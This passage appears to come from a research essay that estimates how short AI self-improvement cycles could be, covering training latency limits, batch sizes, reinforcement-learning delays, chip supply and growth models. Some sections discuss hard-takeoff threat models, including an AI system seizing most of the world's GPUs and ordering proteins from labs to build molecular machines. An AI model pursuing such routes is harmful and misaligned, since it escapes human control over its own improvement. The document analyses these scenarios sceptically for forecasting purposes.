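least duration = number of updates × layer passes per update × delay per pass

In their simplified model, each layer has two matrix multiplications that must happen in sequence. The data pass through both going forwards and again going back, so a model with L layers needs 4L sequential steps per update. Each step takes at least 9 microseconds. About half of this is the A100's minimum of 4.5 microseconds per multiplication, and the rest is the time GPUs need to exchange results over a network. Adding more GPUs doesn't reduce either delay.

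The number of updates is the total amount of training text divided by the batch size B, the amount of text per update. For the total, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use the Chinchilla rule, a finding by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues that developers get the best model for their computation if they train it on about 20 tokens per parameter. For a model with N parameters, this gives

least duration = (20N / B) × 4L × 9 microseconds

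With 100 layers and batches of 4 million tokens, each update takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. A three-month run can therefore fit about 2.2 billion updates and process 8.6 × 10^15 tokens, enough for a model with 430 trillion parameters. Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, so the run uses about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. On these assumptions, this is the "latency wall", the largest run that any number of GPUs could complete in three months.

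For a permitted time t and a delay per pass δ, the general formula for a dense model is

largest run = (3/160) × (B × t / (L × δ))² FLOP

The square arises because doubling the time allows twice as many tokens and, by the Chinchilla rule, a model twice as large. It also magnifies errors, so if the true delay is three times as long as assumed, the wall is nine times lower. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that their estimate could be off by one or two orders of magnitude.

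### Efficiency falls first

The wall applies to a developer willing to leave most of the hardware idle. To keep the GPUs busy, the developer has to send many small pieces of each batch through the layers one after another, which triples the shortest possible update time. If latency is the only constraint, the largest efficient run is then about 3 × 10^30 FLOP, a ninth of the wall's size.

Bandwidth usually becomes a problem sooner than delay does. Training a model twice as large in the same three months takes four times as many GPUs, but each batch involves only twice as much arithmetic, so each GPU does half as much of it. Smaller pieces of work need more data per calculation. For example, halving the width of two square matrices cuts the arithmetic needed to multiply them to an eighth, but cuts the data only to a quarter. As the pieces shrink, the GPUs eventually spend more time moving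 data than calculating.

In the simulations, clusters of H100s used their hardware efficiently for training runs of up to about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. The older A100s stayed efficient up to a slightly larger size, 3 × 10^28 FLOP, because the H100's arithmetic speed had improved more than its memory and network connections. Beyond these sizes, each extra GPU speeds up a run by less, until at the latency wall adding GPUs no longer helps. Cost may well limit training runs before either of these limits matters, since a run of 10^30 FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars at the rental prices of September 2024.

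The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and that the computation in frontier runs grows about fivefold per year. Efficiency falls at 40 times Grok 4's computation, and the wall is at 40,000 times. At fivefold growth, the largest runs would reach the point where efficiency falls about two years after Grok 4, and the wall between six and seven years after it.

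### The critical batch size

Up to a point, larger batches raise both limits by reducing the number of updates a run needs. A batch is a sample of text, and its gradient is a noisy estimate of the gradient for all text. A larger batch reduces the noise, so each update can make more progress. Once the estimate is good, more text hardly improves it. The critical batch size is the point beyond which larger batches stop saving updates in proportion to their size.

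Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula that Sam McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018:

progress per update = greatest possible progress / (1 + noise scale / B)

The noise scale measures how much the gradient varies between pieces of text. A batch a tenth the size of the noise scale gives 9% of the greatest possible progress per update, a batch of equal size gives 50%, and one ten times as large gives 91%. The first tenfold increase makes each update 5.5 times as productive, but the second makes it only 1.8 times as productive. The noise scale grows during training because, when a model is already nearly right, it takes more text to identify its remaining errors.

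Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, define the critical batch size more precisely, as the one at which a run needs 20% more updates than it would if doubling the batch always halved their number. They found that the number of updates follows a simple curve:

updates = a + k/B

Here *a* and *k* are constants for a given model and target. The run needs at least *a* updates, however large the batches. By this curve, a run at the critical batch size takes up to about six times that minimum, so larger batches could make it at most about six times as fast. A developer with spare hardware could roughly triple the speed with batches five times the critical size, but the run would use about two-thirds more computation.

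The wall depends heavily on how quickly the critical batch size grows. From the theory behind the noise scale, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect it to grow roughly with the cube root of the number of parameters. Developers also tend to give larger models more layers, and the two effects nearly cancel. Zhang and colleagues trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and found that the critical batch size grew faster than this, and that it depended on the amount of training text and hardly at all on model size. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives their result as 17.75 × D^0.47 tokens for a run on D tokens, so a hundred times as much text allows batches about nine times as large. It calculates that this faster growth would postpone the fall in efficiency to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP.

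Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size directly in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*. They took saved versions of two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and trained each a little further with different batch sizes to find the largest batch that did not make the model worse. In both models this size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 17 million tokens, four times the figure in the 2024 calculation. By starting with a small batch size and doubling it twice, they trained the smaller model to a slightly better result with 43% fewer updates.

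Merrill and colleagues also found that the noise scale underestimates the critical batch size by several orders of magnitude, which weakens the case for the slow growth that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed. The plateau is less encouraging for very large runs because it suggests that batches cannot keep growing throughout training. They leave open whether the plateau is compatible with the growth that Zhang and colleagues found.

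Developers have gone well past these figures. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its largest V4 model on 33 trillion tokens, in batches of up to 94.4 million. The formula from Zhang and colleagues gives about 40 million for that amount of text. DeepSeek updated most of the weights with a newer method called Muon, and Epoch AI had suggested that alternative methods might allow larger batches. DeepSeek's batch size is only suggestive evidence about the critical batch size, because a developer may accept some wasted computation in exchange for speed.

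### A run of today's size, and a run in one day

This DeepSeek model, V4-Pro, shows how little latency matters at present. Processing 33 trillion tokens in batches of 94.4 million takes about 350,000 updates. The model has 61 layers, so each update needs 244 passes of 9 microseconds, or 2.2 milliseconds:

350,000 × 2.2 milliseconds = about 13 minutes

This estimate is somewhat too low, because the run began with smaller batches and a real layer has more than two sequential steps. But even if the true minimum time is ten times higher, it is only about two hours.

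The arithmetic takes far longer. V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, so its training took about 10^25 FLOP. On 16,000 H100s working at 40% of their top speed for 16-bit numbers, this training would take 18 days, about 2,000 times the latency floor. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, on around 16,000 GPUs for about two months. According to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, a single matrix multiplication in present training runs typically keeps a GPU busy for 1 to 10 milliseconds, so a few microseconds of delay make almost no difference.

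A hard takeoff that depended on training runs would need much shorter ones. The largest possible run scales with the square of the time allowed, so a one-day run can be at most 1/8,100 as large as a 90-day run. The table gives the limits from latency alone, in FLOP, for the 2024 assumptions and for a model with the depth, batch size and sparsity of V4-Pro.

| Permitted time | 2024 assumptions | Like V4-Pro |
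|---|---|---|
| Three months | 2 × 10^31 | 1 × 10^33 |
| One week | 1 × 10^29 | 6 × 10^30 |
| One day | 3 × 10^27 | 1 × 10^29 |
| One hour | 5 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^26 |

On either set of assumptions, latency would allow a run as large as Grok 4's to finish within a day. The minimum time is about ten hours on the 2024 assumptions and an hour and a half for a model shaped like V4-Pro. Hardware would prevent a one-day run, since it would take about 15 million H100s running at 40% of their top speed, and the chips would probably not reach 40%. The bandwidth limit on a run's size shrinks with the square of the time allowed, so on the 2024 assumptions an efficient one-day run on H100s could be no larger than about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a two-hundredth of Grok 4's.

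The latency wall is therefore a poor argument against a hard takeoff. It would matter only if an AI system had far more chips than anyone has today, or needed a much larger training run for each improvement.

### Faster connections and flatter models

Developers could also raise this limit by shortening the delay per pass. A tenfold reduction would allow runs a hundred times as large. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think technology like today's can hardly do better than that, because the delay would then be only a few times as long as a single access to main memory takes.

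Lower latency alone would do little for efficiency. In the simulation, reducing latency raised the limit on efficient training with H100s from 2 × 10^28 to 1 × 10^29 FLOP. Making the connections between all GPUs in the cluster as fast as those within one server raised it to 4 × 10^29 FLOP, and both changes together raised it to 5 × 10^31 FLOP.

Past trends give little reason to expect latency to improve suddenly. Epoch AI reports that between 2017 and 2024 latency improved more slowly than any other relevant measure of hardware performance. The B200's longer memory delay fits this pattern.

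Models with fewer layers would need fewer passes. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated the usual depth from the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, where the number of layers grew as N^0.27. Hoffmann and colleagues had not tested whether this depth was best. By that rule, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters would have about 170 layers. V4-Pro has only 61, so a large sparse model can evidently have far fewer layers than the rule implies. But a model with fewer layers can do less sequential computation per token, which seemed to matter in the experiments with simulated humanoids.

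The effect of sparsity is harder to predict. A model that divides each layer into E sub-networks and uses one of them per token does less arithmetic for its size, which on its own reduces the size of the largest run that fits into a given time. Sparsity allows larger runs only if the critical batch size grows faster than the square root of E, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph knew of no evidence on whether it does.

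A developer in a hurry could also train on less text. At the same batch size, halving the number of tokens halves the number of updates. Epoch AI dismisses this option because it yields less ability per unit of computation, but it might be worthwhile for a system with plenty of chips and little time.

### Training in loosely linked groups

In ordinary training, all the GPUs combine their gradients for every update. If they are in different data centres, each update has to wait for messages between them. Light in an optical fibre takes about 50 milliseconds to travel 10,000 kilometres, so 350,000 updates with one round trip each would add almost ten hours to a run.

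DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", avoids most of this waiting. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model on different data. The groups combine their results only after a fixed number of updates, then continue from the combined model. If the groups in the example combined results every hundred updates, the messages would add less than six minutes.

*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) tested DiLoCo on models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters. DiLoCo cut communication by a factor of more than 100, and the models performed better than models trained the ordinary way on the same amount of text. This is good evidence that frequent communication between groups is unnecessary, though frontier models are far larger. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports that OpenAI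 and Google have already trained GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro across several clusters, but it does not report how often the clusters exchanged results.

DiLoCo removes the delay between groups but not the delay within each group, which still has to pass every batch through all its layers. It would raise the latency wall only if adding groups reduced the number of updates each group has to make, as a larger batch does.

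When the training of its mixture-of-experts models became unstable, DeepSeek used older weights to choose the sub-networks for each token several updates in advance, and training became more stable. So even when updates must happen in order, some of the work in each update can use old information instead of waiting for the latest result.

### Long attempts in reinforcement learning

After first training a model on text, developers use reinforcement learning to teach it to reason and carry out tasks. The model attempts a set of problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and an update makes successful behaviour more likely. In the strictest version, the updated model has to produce the next set of attempts, so each update must wait for the longest attempt in its set to finish.

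This makes the sequential part of an update much longer, because the model writes each attempt one token at a time. At 234 tokens per second, the highest speed Erdil gives for Llama 3 70B on H100s, an attempt of 100,000 tokens takes seven minutes. The unavoidable delay in an ordinary update of V4-Pro is 2.2 milliseconds. A thousand of the longer updates in a row would take five days, however many GPUs the developer had. Latency could slow a takeoff here in a way that it does not in ordinary training.

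Engineers already notice this delay in reinforcement learning. According to *DORA* (2026), generating attempts takes 50% to 80% of the time for each update. A few very long attempts cause much of the delay. In *RollPacker* (2025), the longest attempts in a batch were 25 to 32 times as long as the typical one, and in *Seer* (2025), waiting for the longest attempts took up nearly half of the generation time. Most of the GPUs sit idle during this wait, which is expensive for a company like xAI, which runs reinforcement learning on 200,000 GPUs according to *Laminar* (2025).

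Some systems reduce the waiting while keeping the strict order. RollPacker starts more problems than it needs, updates the model once enough attempts have finished, and sets the unfinished problems aside to run together in a later batch. Seer speeds up the longest attempts with speculative decoding, without changing what the model learns from.

Asynchronous training lets updates continue while long attempts are still running, so the model learns partly from attempts that older versions of it began. *DARTS* (2026) and *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explain that this can make training unstable or the final model worse. According to Laminar, allowing attempts to be only one update old is not enough to keep the longest ones from delaying training.

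In 2025, both RollPacker and Seer reported that many practitioners preferred to wait for every attempt to finish because of these risks. By September 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reported that DeepSeek used asynchronous training for nearly all its reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had experimented with different ways of releasing new problems. When it released them a whole batch at a time, its measures of training progress swung wildly. When it released them one by one as earlier problems finished, long attempts still caused delays. In the published system, attempts and training share the same GPUs, and training interrupts the unfinished attempts whenever enough finished ones have accumulated.

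Asynchronous training hides delay without removing it, as a GPU does when it switches between tasks. The model keeps learning from short attempts while a long one runs, but it cannot learn from the outcome of a seven-minute attempt until the seven minutes have passed. The more often a long attempt depends on the lesson from an earlier one, the more this delay slows learning. If a model could improve at research only through hour-long attempts, each building on the result of the last, it could learn from at most 24 of them in a day.

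Faster text generation would shorten some of these attempts, but Laminar notes that the model's environment also causes delay. An AI learning to do research may have to wait during an attempt for a program to run or an experiment to finish.

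## How short one improvement cycle can be

An improvement cycle includes thinking about what to change, running experiments to test the change and, for most large improvements, doing a training run. If the improvement involves new hardware, somebody also has to manufacture it. When these stages happen one after another, the cycle takes as long as all of them combined.

In a rough research note for Forethought, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson estimates that training a leading model takes about three months, while one to two years pass between frontier models. Most of a cycle is therefore spent on stages other than training. The stages partly overlap, because developers can look for better algorithms while the next model trains.

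### Thinking

Suppose designing a successor takes 10 million tokens of reasoning, each of which depends on the ones before it. By Erdil's conversion, this is about 4 million words, which would take a fast typist 28 working weeks to type. At 50 tokens per second, the reasoning takes 200,000 seconds, or 2.3 days. At 1,000 tokens per second, it takes 2.8 hours.

The length of this chain is a guess. A project with a billion dependent tokens would take 12 days at the higher speed and nearly eight months at the lower one. Thinking time alone could rule out a takeoff of a few weeks only if chains were about that long.

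### Experiments

Faster thinking does not speed up an experiment that is already running. If a 60-day cycle consists of 30 days of thinking and 30 days of experiments, instant thinking would shorten it to 30 days, so by Amdahl's law progress can at most double in speed. If experiments took a tenth of the cycle, progress could become up to ten times as fast.

Experiments seem to be a large part of AI research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that in 2024 most of OpenAI's computing power for research and development went to experiments and other research, not to final training runs. This is a share of computation, though, and a lab can run many experiments at once. The calendar time depends on how many experiments must run one after another because each design depends on the previous result.

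For example, suppose each of 20 such rounds trains a small model with 10^22 FLOP. On 1,000 H100s at 40% of their top speed, a round takes seven hours and all 20 take almost six days. On 10,000 H100s, a round takes 42 minutes and all 20 take 14 hours. More hardware can greatly shorten the experiments, if a lab has it to spare and if small models are a good guide to large ones. It helps less with tests of long tasks. If an AI agent needs a day to finish a research task, testing whether a new version does it better also takes about a day.

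### Cannell's bound on retraining

Cannell tries to estimate how short the training stage can be in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*. In 2023, he estimated that the world had fewer than a million high-end GPUs. At 10^15 operations per second each, a million GPUs can do about 10^26 FLOP per day.

Cannell bases his estimate of the computation needed for a human-level system on the brain. A brain performs perhaps 10^14 synaptic operations per second, and he allows it a billion seconds (32 years) of learning, which makes 10^23 operations. GPUs are less suited to this work than the brain, partly because they fetch data much more slowly than they calculate, so he raises the estimate to between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP. He assumes that each further level of ability takes ten times as much computation as the last, though he notes that the gap between successive GPT models looks more like a factor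 of a hundred.

If reaching human level takes 10^26 FLOP, the first level above it takes 10^27, or ten days on all the world's high-end GPUs together. If reaching human level takes only 10^24 FLOP, the first level above it takes 2.4 hours, the second a day and the third ten days. Cannell says that perhaps three levels would fit into a week in this case, but by his own figures they take 11 days.

On these assumptions, each cycle takes ten times as long as the one before, so progress slows down instead of exploding. But Cannell deliberately leaves better software out of this calculation. If each cycle also made training ten times as efficient, the next cycle would take no longer than the last.

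### The same bound with newer figures

The world now has far more chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that roughly 12 to 16 million were in operation. These totals weight each chip by its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains. At Cannell's 10^15 operations per second per chip, 16 million H100s can do 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP per day, about 14 times his figure.

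Training runs have grown as well. Grok 4 was trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, five times Cannell's highest estimate for a human-level system. Davidson assumes 10^29 FLOP for the first system that can fully automate AI research. The table shows how long the next levels would take if all the chips in the world worked on them at full speed and each level took ten times as much computation as the one before.

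| Computation for the starting system | First further level, 2023 chips | First further level, chips at end of 2025 | Second further level, chips at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2.4 hours | 10 minutes | 1.7 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP | 10 days | 17 hours | 7 days |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 50 days | 3.6 days | 36 days |
| 10^29 FLOP (Davidson) | 27 years | 2 years | 20 years |

At 40% of top speed, all of these times would be 2.5 times as long. But Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that total computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, which would cancel out the slowdown.

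Whether Cannell's bound has weakened or strengthened since 2023 therefore depends on how much compute it takes to train the starting system. If 10^26 FLOP is enough to reach human level, the new chips have made the bound much too weak to prevent a hard takeoff. If it takes 10^29 FLOP, retraining would be extremely slow without better software.

### Testing Cannell's conditions

Cannell considered a fast explosion unlikely because it would require several things at once. The AI system would have to control a very large share of the world's GPUs for at least a day and have a huge design advantage over other developers. Training spread across the world would have to work about as well as training in one place, and reaching human level would have to take no more than about 10^24 FLOP.

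Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s in December 2025, more than Cannell's figure for the whole world in 2023. A system inside such a company would start with all the computing power that Cannell thought it would have to rent or steal, although about half of OpenAI's capacity served customers in 2025. But it would have less to gain by taking over other people's chips, since even seizing all 16 million in operation would increase its computing power only about ninefold.

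Cannell expected cycles to take 10 to 100 times as long without efficient training across distant sites. That range still looks about right. Epoch AI put the largest known data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic, at about 700,000 H100s, or roughly 4% of the chips in operation. Training there would take 23 times as long as training on all of those chips. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has since become the largest, and Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The experiments with DiLoCo suggest that developers could avoid much of this slowdown, but only with models of up to 10 billion parameters.

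The low estimate for human-level training, 10^24 FLOP, has held up worst. Grok 4's training run used 500 times as much computation and did not produce a system that could take over AI research. Cannell's estimate from the brain suggests that human-level learning is possible with 10^24 FLOP, so that much could still be enough one day, but only with better algorithms.

These figures give a rough length for a whole cycle. A lab with all of OpenAI's computing capacity could retrain a model as large as Grok 4, using a better algorithm and the same amount of computation, in 8.3 days if its chips ran at 40% of top speed. Adding 14 hours of experiments and 2.8 hours of thinking brings the cycle to about nine days, so ten cycles would take three months. With every chip that was in operation at the end of 2025, a cycle would take about a day and a half, and ten would take just over two weeks. Both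 totals are optimistic, because limited bandwidth would make it hard to keep the chips at 40% during such short runs. They also assume that every cycle produces an improvement worth retraining for.

### New chips

Manufacturing chips is far slower. Cannell gives a lead time of months or years for new GPUs, and Ord allows decades for a new chip-printing technology. Finished chips also have to be installed in data centres. According to Epoch AI, this took the cloud company CoreWeave about three months in early 2025 but only weeks by the end of the year.

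The world's stock of computing power grows about threefold per year, or only about 10% per month. In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues expect a tenfold increase in the number of AI chips to take until the end of 2028. An AI system would therefore have to run on nearly the same chips throughout a hard takeoff.

Yudkowsky suggests that an AI system that had used up the quick gains could avoid relying on the factories. It could work out how proteins fold and email DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some within 72 hours. It could use those proteins to build molecular machines, which would then build much faster processors. Cannell thinks this would fail because living cells are already close to the best molecular machines that anyone could practically build. He thinks the result would be something like a million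 brains in vats, which would need years or decades to learn.

The 72 hours cover only one delivery. A working molecular factory would presumably take many rounds of design and testing, and each round would mean waiting for another delivery unless the AI system could predict the results. At three days per round, 50 rounds would take five months.

### Improving without retraining

Software improvement cycles are more likely to be short. Some improvements can be made to an existing model. Davidson lists better prompts, better tool use, programs such as Auto-GPT that let a model work through a task in many steps, and more efficient ways of running the model. Fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model with a little extra training, may also count. An AI system could rewrite a prompt in seconds and test the new version in minutes, so this kind of cycle could be thousands of times shorter than one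 that includes a full training run.

Some of these gains have obvious limits. Quantization, one of Davidson's examples, stores each weight in fewer bits. The number of bits can be halved only four times, from 16 to one. If each halving made the model 26% faster, the top of Erdil's range, the total gain would be a factor of 2.5.

Prompts and tools have no limit that is as easy to calculate, though Ord thinks an agent that kept redesigning its own scaffold around an unchanged model would be very unlikely to take off. Fine-tuning could go further because it changes the model itself, but when it uses reinforcement learning, it has to wait for the results of long attempts.

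This is the most important gap in the case against a hard takeoff. Davidson says that improvements of this kind could allow a very fast takeoff, and he leaves them out of his estimates of how much retraining would slow progress. Ord's expectation seems plausible, but nobody has shown how much a fixed model can improve this way.

### Whether retraining would stop a software explosion

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that once AI automates AI research, better software could speed up the search for still better software, even without more chips. One objection is that each new generation takes months to train. Davidson responds to this objection in a note on retraining.

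He begins with an estimate that software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles, though the true number could be as low as two or higher than ten. For the whole cycle to run twice as fast, training time must also halve. Developers can achieve this by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the computation, instead of training a better one. The pace then doubles after six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. If only one doubling were needed without retraining, two would be needed with it, so retraining causes the largest proportional delay in the most explosive scenarios.

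Davidson warns that retraining could cause a much longer delay if developers cannot parallelise training enough. For now they can parallelise much further, since the time for a training run like V4-Pro's could halve about 11 times before it reached the latency floor.

He also built a simple numerical model, which gives longer delays. It starts with a system that has just taken 100 days to train and can fully automate AI research. Half the computing power then goes to research and half to further training. Progress is slow at first because new training adds little to the 100 days already done. Total effective training, which counts both computation and better algorithms, reaches 2.5 times its starting value after 100 days and 13 times after 200.

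The table shows how many months pass before capability becomes infinite in the model. Davidson does not expect this to happen in reality, where progress would reach some other limit first.

| Software doublings before the pace doubles | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
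| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

The delays are longer here because Davidson assumes that training still takes 30 or 100 days when full automation arrives. If automation came gradually, developers would probably have shortened their training runs by then, and the result would be closer to the 20% estimate.

Even the fastest case without retraining takes almost six weeks, and in that case research starts out more than twice as fast as in the other rows. These figures depend on guesses about the pace of research, so they cannot set a firm minimum. The model also lets training continue from where it left off. Erdil has made a version in which each new AI model must start from scratch, which is closer to the original objection.

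Cannell doubts that software can suddenly become many times more efficient. He argues that evolution and human researchers both arrived at neural networks, so a radically better design must be very hard to find. He adds that programmers have needed only a few years to get the most out of each new generation of video game hardware. But gradual progress can also be fast. Epoch AI reports that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Hardware explains little of this decline, since AI chips become only about 30% more cost-effective per year.

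Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that after full automation, software could become 6 to 16 orders of magnitude more efficient before reaching its limits. If each nine-day cycle brought a tenfold gain, reaching those limits would take two to five months. That is a generous assumption, since a tenfold gain equals about a year of recent progress from software and hardware combined.

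Training data could add delays. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* points out that developers now get high-quality data largely from human work, and that AI systems above human level would have to produce better data themselves. It concludes that this need would slow an explosion but not stop it.

### One fast mind or many copies

Yudkowsky points out that people invented agriculture, science and computers but could not use them to speed up their neurons or enlarge their brains. An AI system could move to faster processors and use the extra speed to find the next improvement. He discusses the returns on speed separately from the returns on population. The difference matters because AI developers can buy parallel copies much more easily than speed.

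One mind that writes 1,000 tokens per second produces as much in total as 20 copies that write 50 each, but it finishes sooner when the work must be done in sequence. If a project consists of 10 million tokens and each depends on the one before, the fast mind finishes in 2.8 hours. The copies take 2.3 days, because only one of them can work at a time. If half the tokens form a chain and the copies can share the rest, they still need more than a day. They match the fast mind only if all the work can be divided evenly among them.

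Economists' models of research include a similar effect. In the model Ord describes, output is proportional to L^λ, where L is the number of researchers and λ is at most 1. A value below 1 means researchers duplicate each other's work or lose time to coordination. With λ = 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers achieve only ten times as much. If the same researchers instead thought a hundred times faster, they could do a hundred times as much thinking in a year without extra duplication.

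In practice, however, the totals are rarely equal, because batching lets the same hardware produce far more text in many slow chains than in one fast chain. Recent chips have widened this gap. The Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) describes an Epoch AI index of how many requests from AI agents a chip can handle at once. By this measure, the capacity of all AI chips sold grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for peak arithmetic speed. This growth allows many more copies to run, but it does not mean that any copy thinks 4.6 times as fast.

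Many copies could still shorten the experimental stage by testing 20 ideas at once instead of one after another, if the ideas do not depend on each other and the lab has enough chips.

Faster thinking barely shortens the cycle once thinking is no longer the slow part. In the nine-day cycle, thinking takes less than three hours, so even infinitely fast thinking would save only about 1% of the time. To shorten the cycle further, the mind would have to manage with fewer experiments or less training.

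## What a shortest cycle time does to the growth curve

If improvement cycles cannot get shorter than some number of days, an intelligence explosion cannot keep accelerating just by running them faster. How fast it can grow then depends on how much each cycle adds. Most mathematical models of self-improvement leave out this minimum cycle time because they treat progress as continuous, with cycles that take no time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord works out which growth curves remain possible when every cycle takes time.

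### Growth that reaches infinity

The usual model makes the speed of progress depend on the capability that AI already has:

dA/dt = k × A^r

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, A is capability, dA/dt is its rate of growth, and k and r are constants. With r = 0, capability grows by the same amount every month. With r = 1, it grows exponentially, so every doubling takes equally long. With r above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and A reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord calls this kind of growth singular. For example, with r = 2 each doubling takes half as long as the last, so if the first takes six months, the second takes three, and infinitely many fit into a year.

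Even a value of r slightly above 1 has this effect. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, solved the equation for r = 1 + 1/n, with k = 1 and a starting value of 1:

A = (n / (n − t))^n

This becomes infinite at t = n, which is t = 1 for r = 2, t = 10 for r = 1.1 and t = 100 for r = 1.01.

Economists have used such models to explain the distant past. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, describes one by Michael Kremer in which a larger population has more ideas, which improve technology, and better technology feeds more people. Population then grows at a rate proportional to the square of its size, so r = 2.

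For AI research, Ord starts from a formula by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. As before, λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. If β is positive, ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and growth with a fixed number of researchers is slower than exponential. If AI does all the research and A measures how efficiently it uses its chips, L is proportional to A and r becomes 1 + λ − β. Growth is then singular if λ is larger than β.

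Davidson estimates that software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles, which corresponds to r = 1.2. Each doubling then takes 13% less time than the last. If the first took six months, capability would become infinite in just under four years. Ord points out that this models how much AI labour there is, not how intelligent it is. He considers it something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

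The idea is older than the recent economic models. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the price of computing halves every four years, and that the halving takes half as long once AI has doubled the research workforce. In his equations, the workforce becomes infinite after 4.6 years if each year's spending could buy, at the starting price, AI labour equal to that of the whole human computer science community. It takes 11.1 years with a tenth of that spending and 21.5 years with a hundredth. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations stop being valid, but he thought a hundredfold increase within 11 years very likely.

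Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, was surprised by how little it takes to produce a singularity. If the world's computing power grows in proportion to its knowledge, and computers produce the knowledge, both grow exponentially. If the number of computers and the power of each computer both grow in proportion to knowledge, total computing power grows with the square of knowledge, and both become infinite in finite time. In a message that Hanson (1999) quotes in *Re: Hans Moravec*, Hal Finney objected that research will not keep growing in proportion to computing power, because of diminishing returns and the difficulty of coordinating more and more computers. In Jones's formula, these effects correspond to a higher β and a lower λ, and they can push r below 1.

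Hardly anyone expects capability to become infinite. Sandberg still criticises economists who reject every model that reaches infinity in finite time, because such a model can fit real growth well and be useful until something outside the model intervenes.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the standard model, any growth faster than exponential becomes infinite at a finite date, but this result depends on the formula. Moravec's 2003 note also includes a model with a growth rate of A × (1 + ln A), where ln is the natural logarithm. Each doubling is again shorter than the last, but the hundredth still takes about a hundredth of a time unit and the thousandth about a thousandth. Because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … eventually exceeds any number, A never becomes infinite at a finite date. The table compares this curve with two others, all starting at A = 1.

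| Growth rate | A at t = 2 | A at t = 5 | A at t = 9 | Infinite at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.4 | 148 | 8,103 | never |
| A^1.1 | 9.3 | 1,024 | 10 billion | t = 10 |
| A × (1 + ln A) | 595 | 10^64 | 10^3,519 | never |

The curve in the last row never becomes infinite, yet it stays far ahead of the singular one until just before t = 10. Whether growth is singular is therefore a poor guide to its speed at any earlier time.

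The futurist Ray Kurzweil prefers a curve like the one in the last row. In *SingularityisNear Appendix*, he argues that finite matter and energy cannot produce infinite knowledge. But they cannot produce 10^3,519 units of it either, so his argument also counts against the curve he prefers. Ord gives a better reason to take this kind of growth seriously. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each becomes slightly more productive as A grows because they learn from each other, the growth rate could be proportional to A × ln A. He admits that a little duplicated work would prevent this. But when each cycle takes some minimum time, growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite is the normal case.

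### Ord's theorem

Feedback often works in steps. Ord explains that if a microphone is 30 metres from the loudspeaker it feeds, the noise gets louder in jumps about a tenth of a second apart, because the sound takes that long to travel back. People often don't notice jumps this close together, so a continuous model works well enough. A continuous model is harder to justify for AI research, where a cycle can take months.

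Ord therefore gives each cycle its own length, T1, T2, T3 and so on. At the end of each cycle, A rises by some finite gain. His theorem says that A becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- The cycle times T1 + T2 + T3 + … add up to a finite total.
- The gains add up to infinity.

Both conditions are necessary for A to grow without limit by a finite date. If the cycle times add up to infinity, only finitely many cycles can end before any given date, and each adds a finite gain, so A is still finite. If the gains have a finite total, A can never exceed its starting value plus that total. The two conditions together are also sufficient, because infinitely many cycles then end by a certain date, and their gains take A past every finite level before that date.

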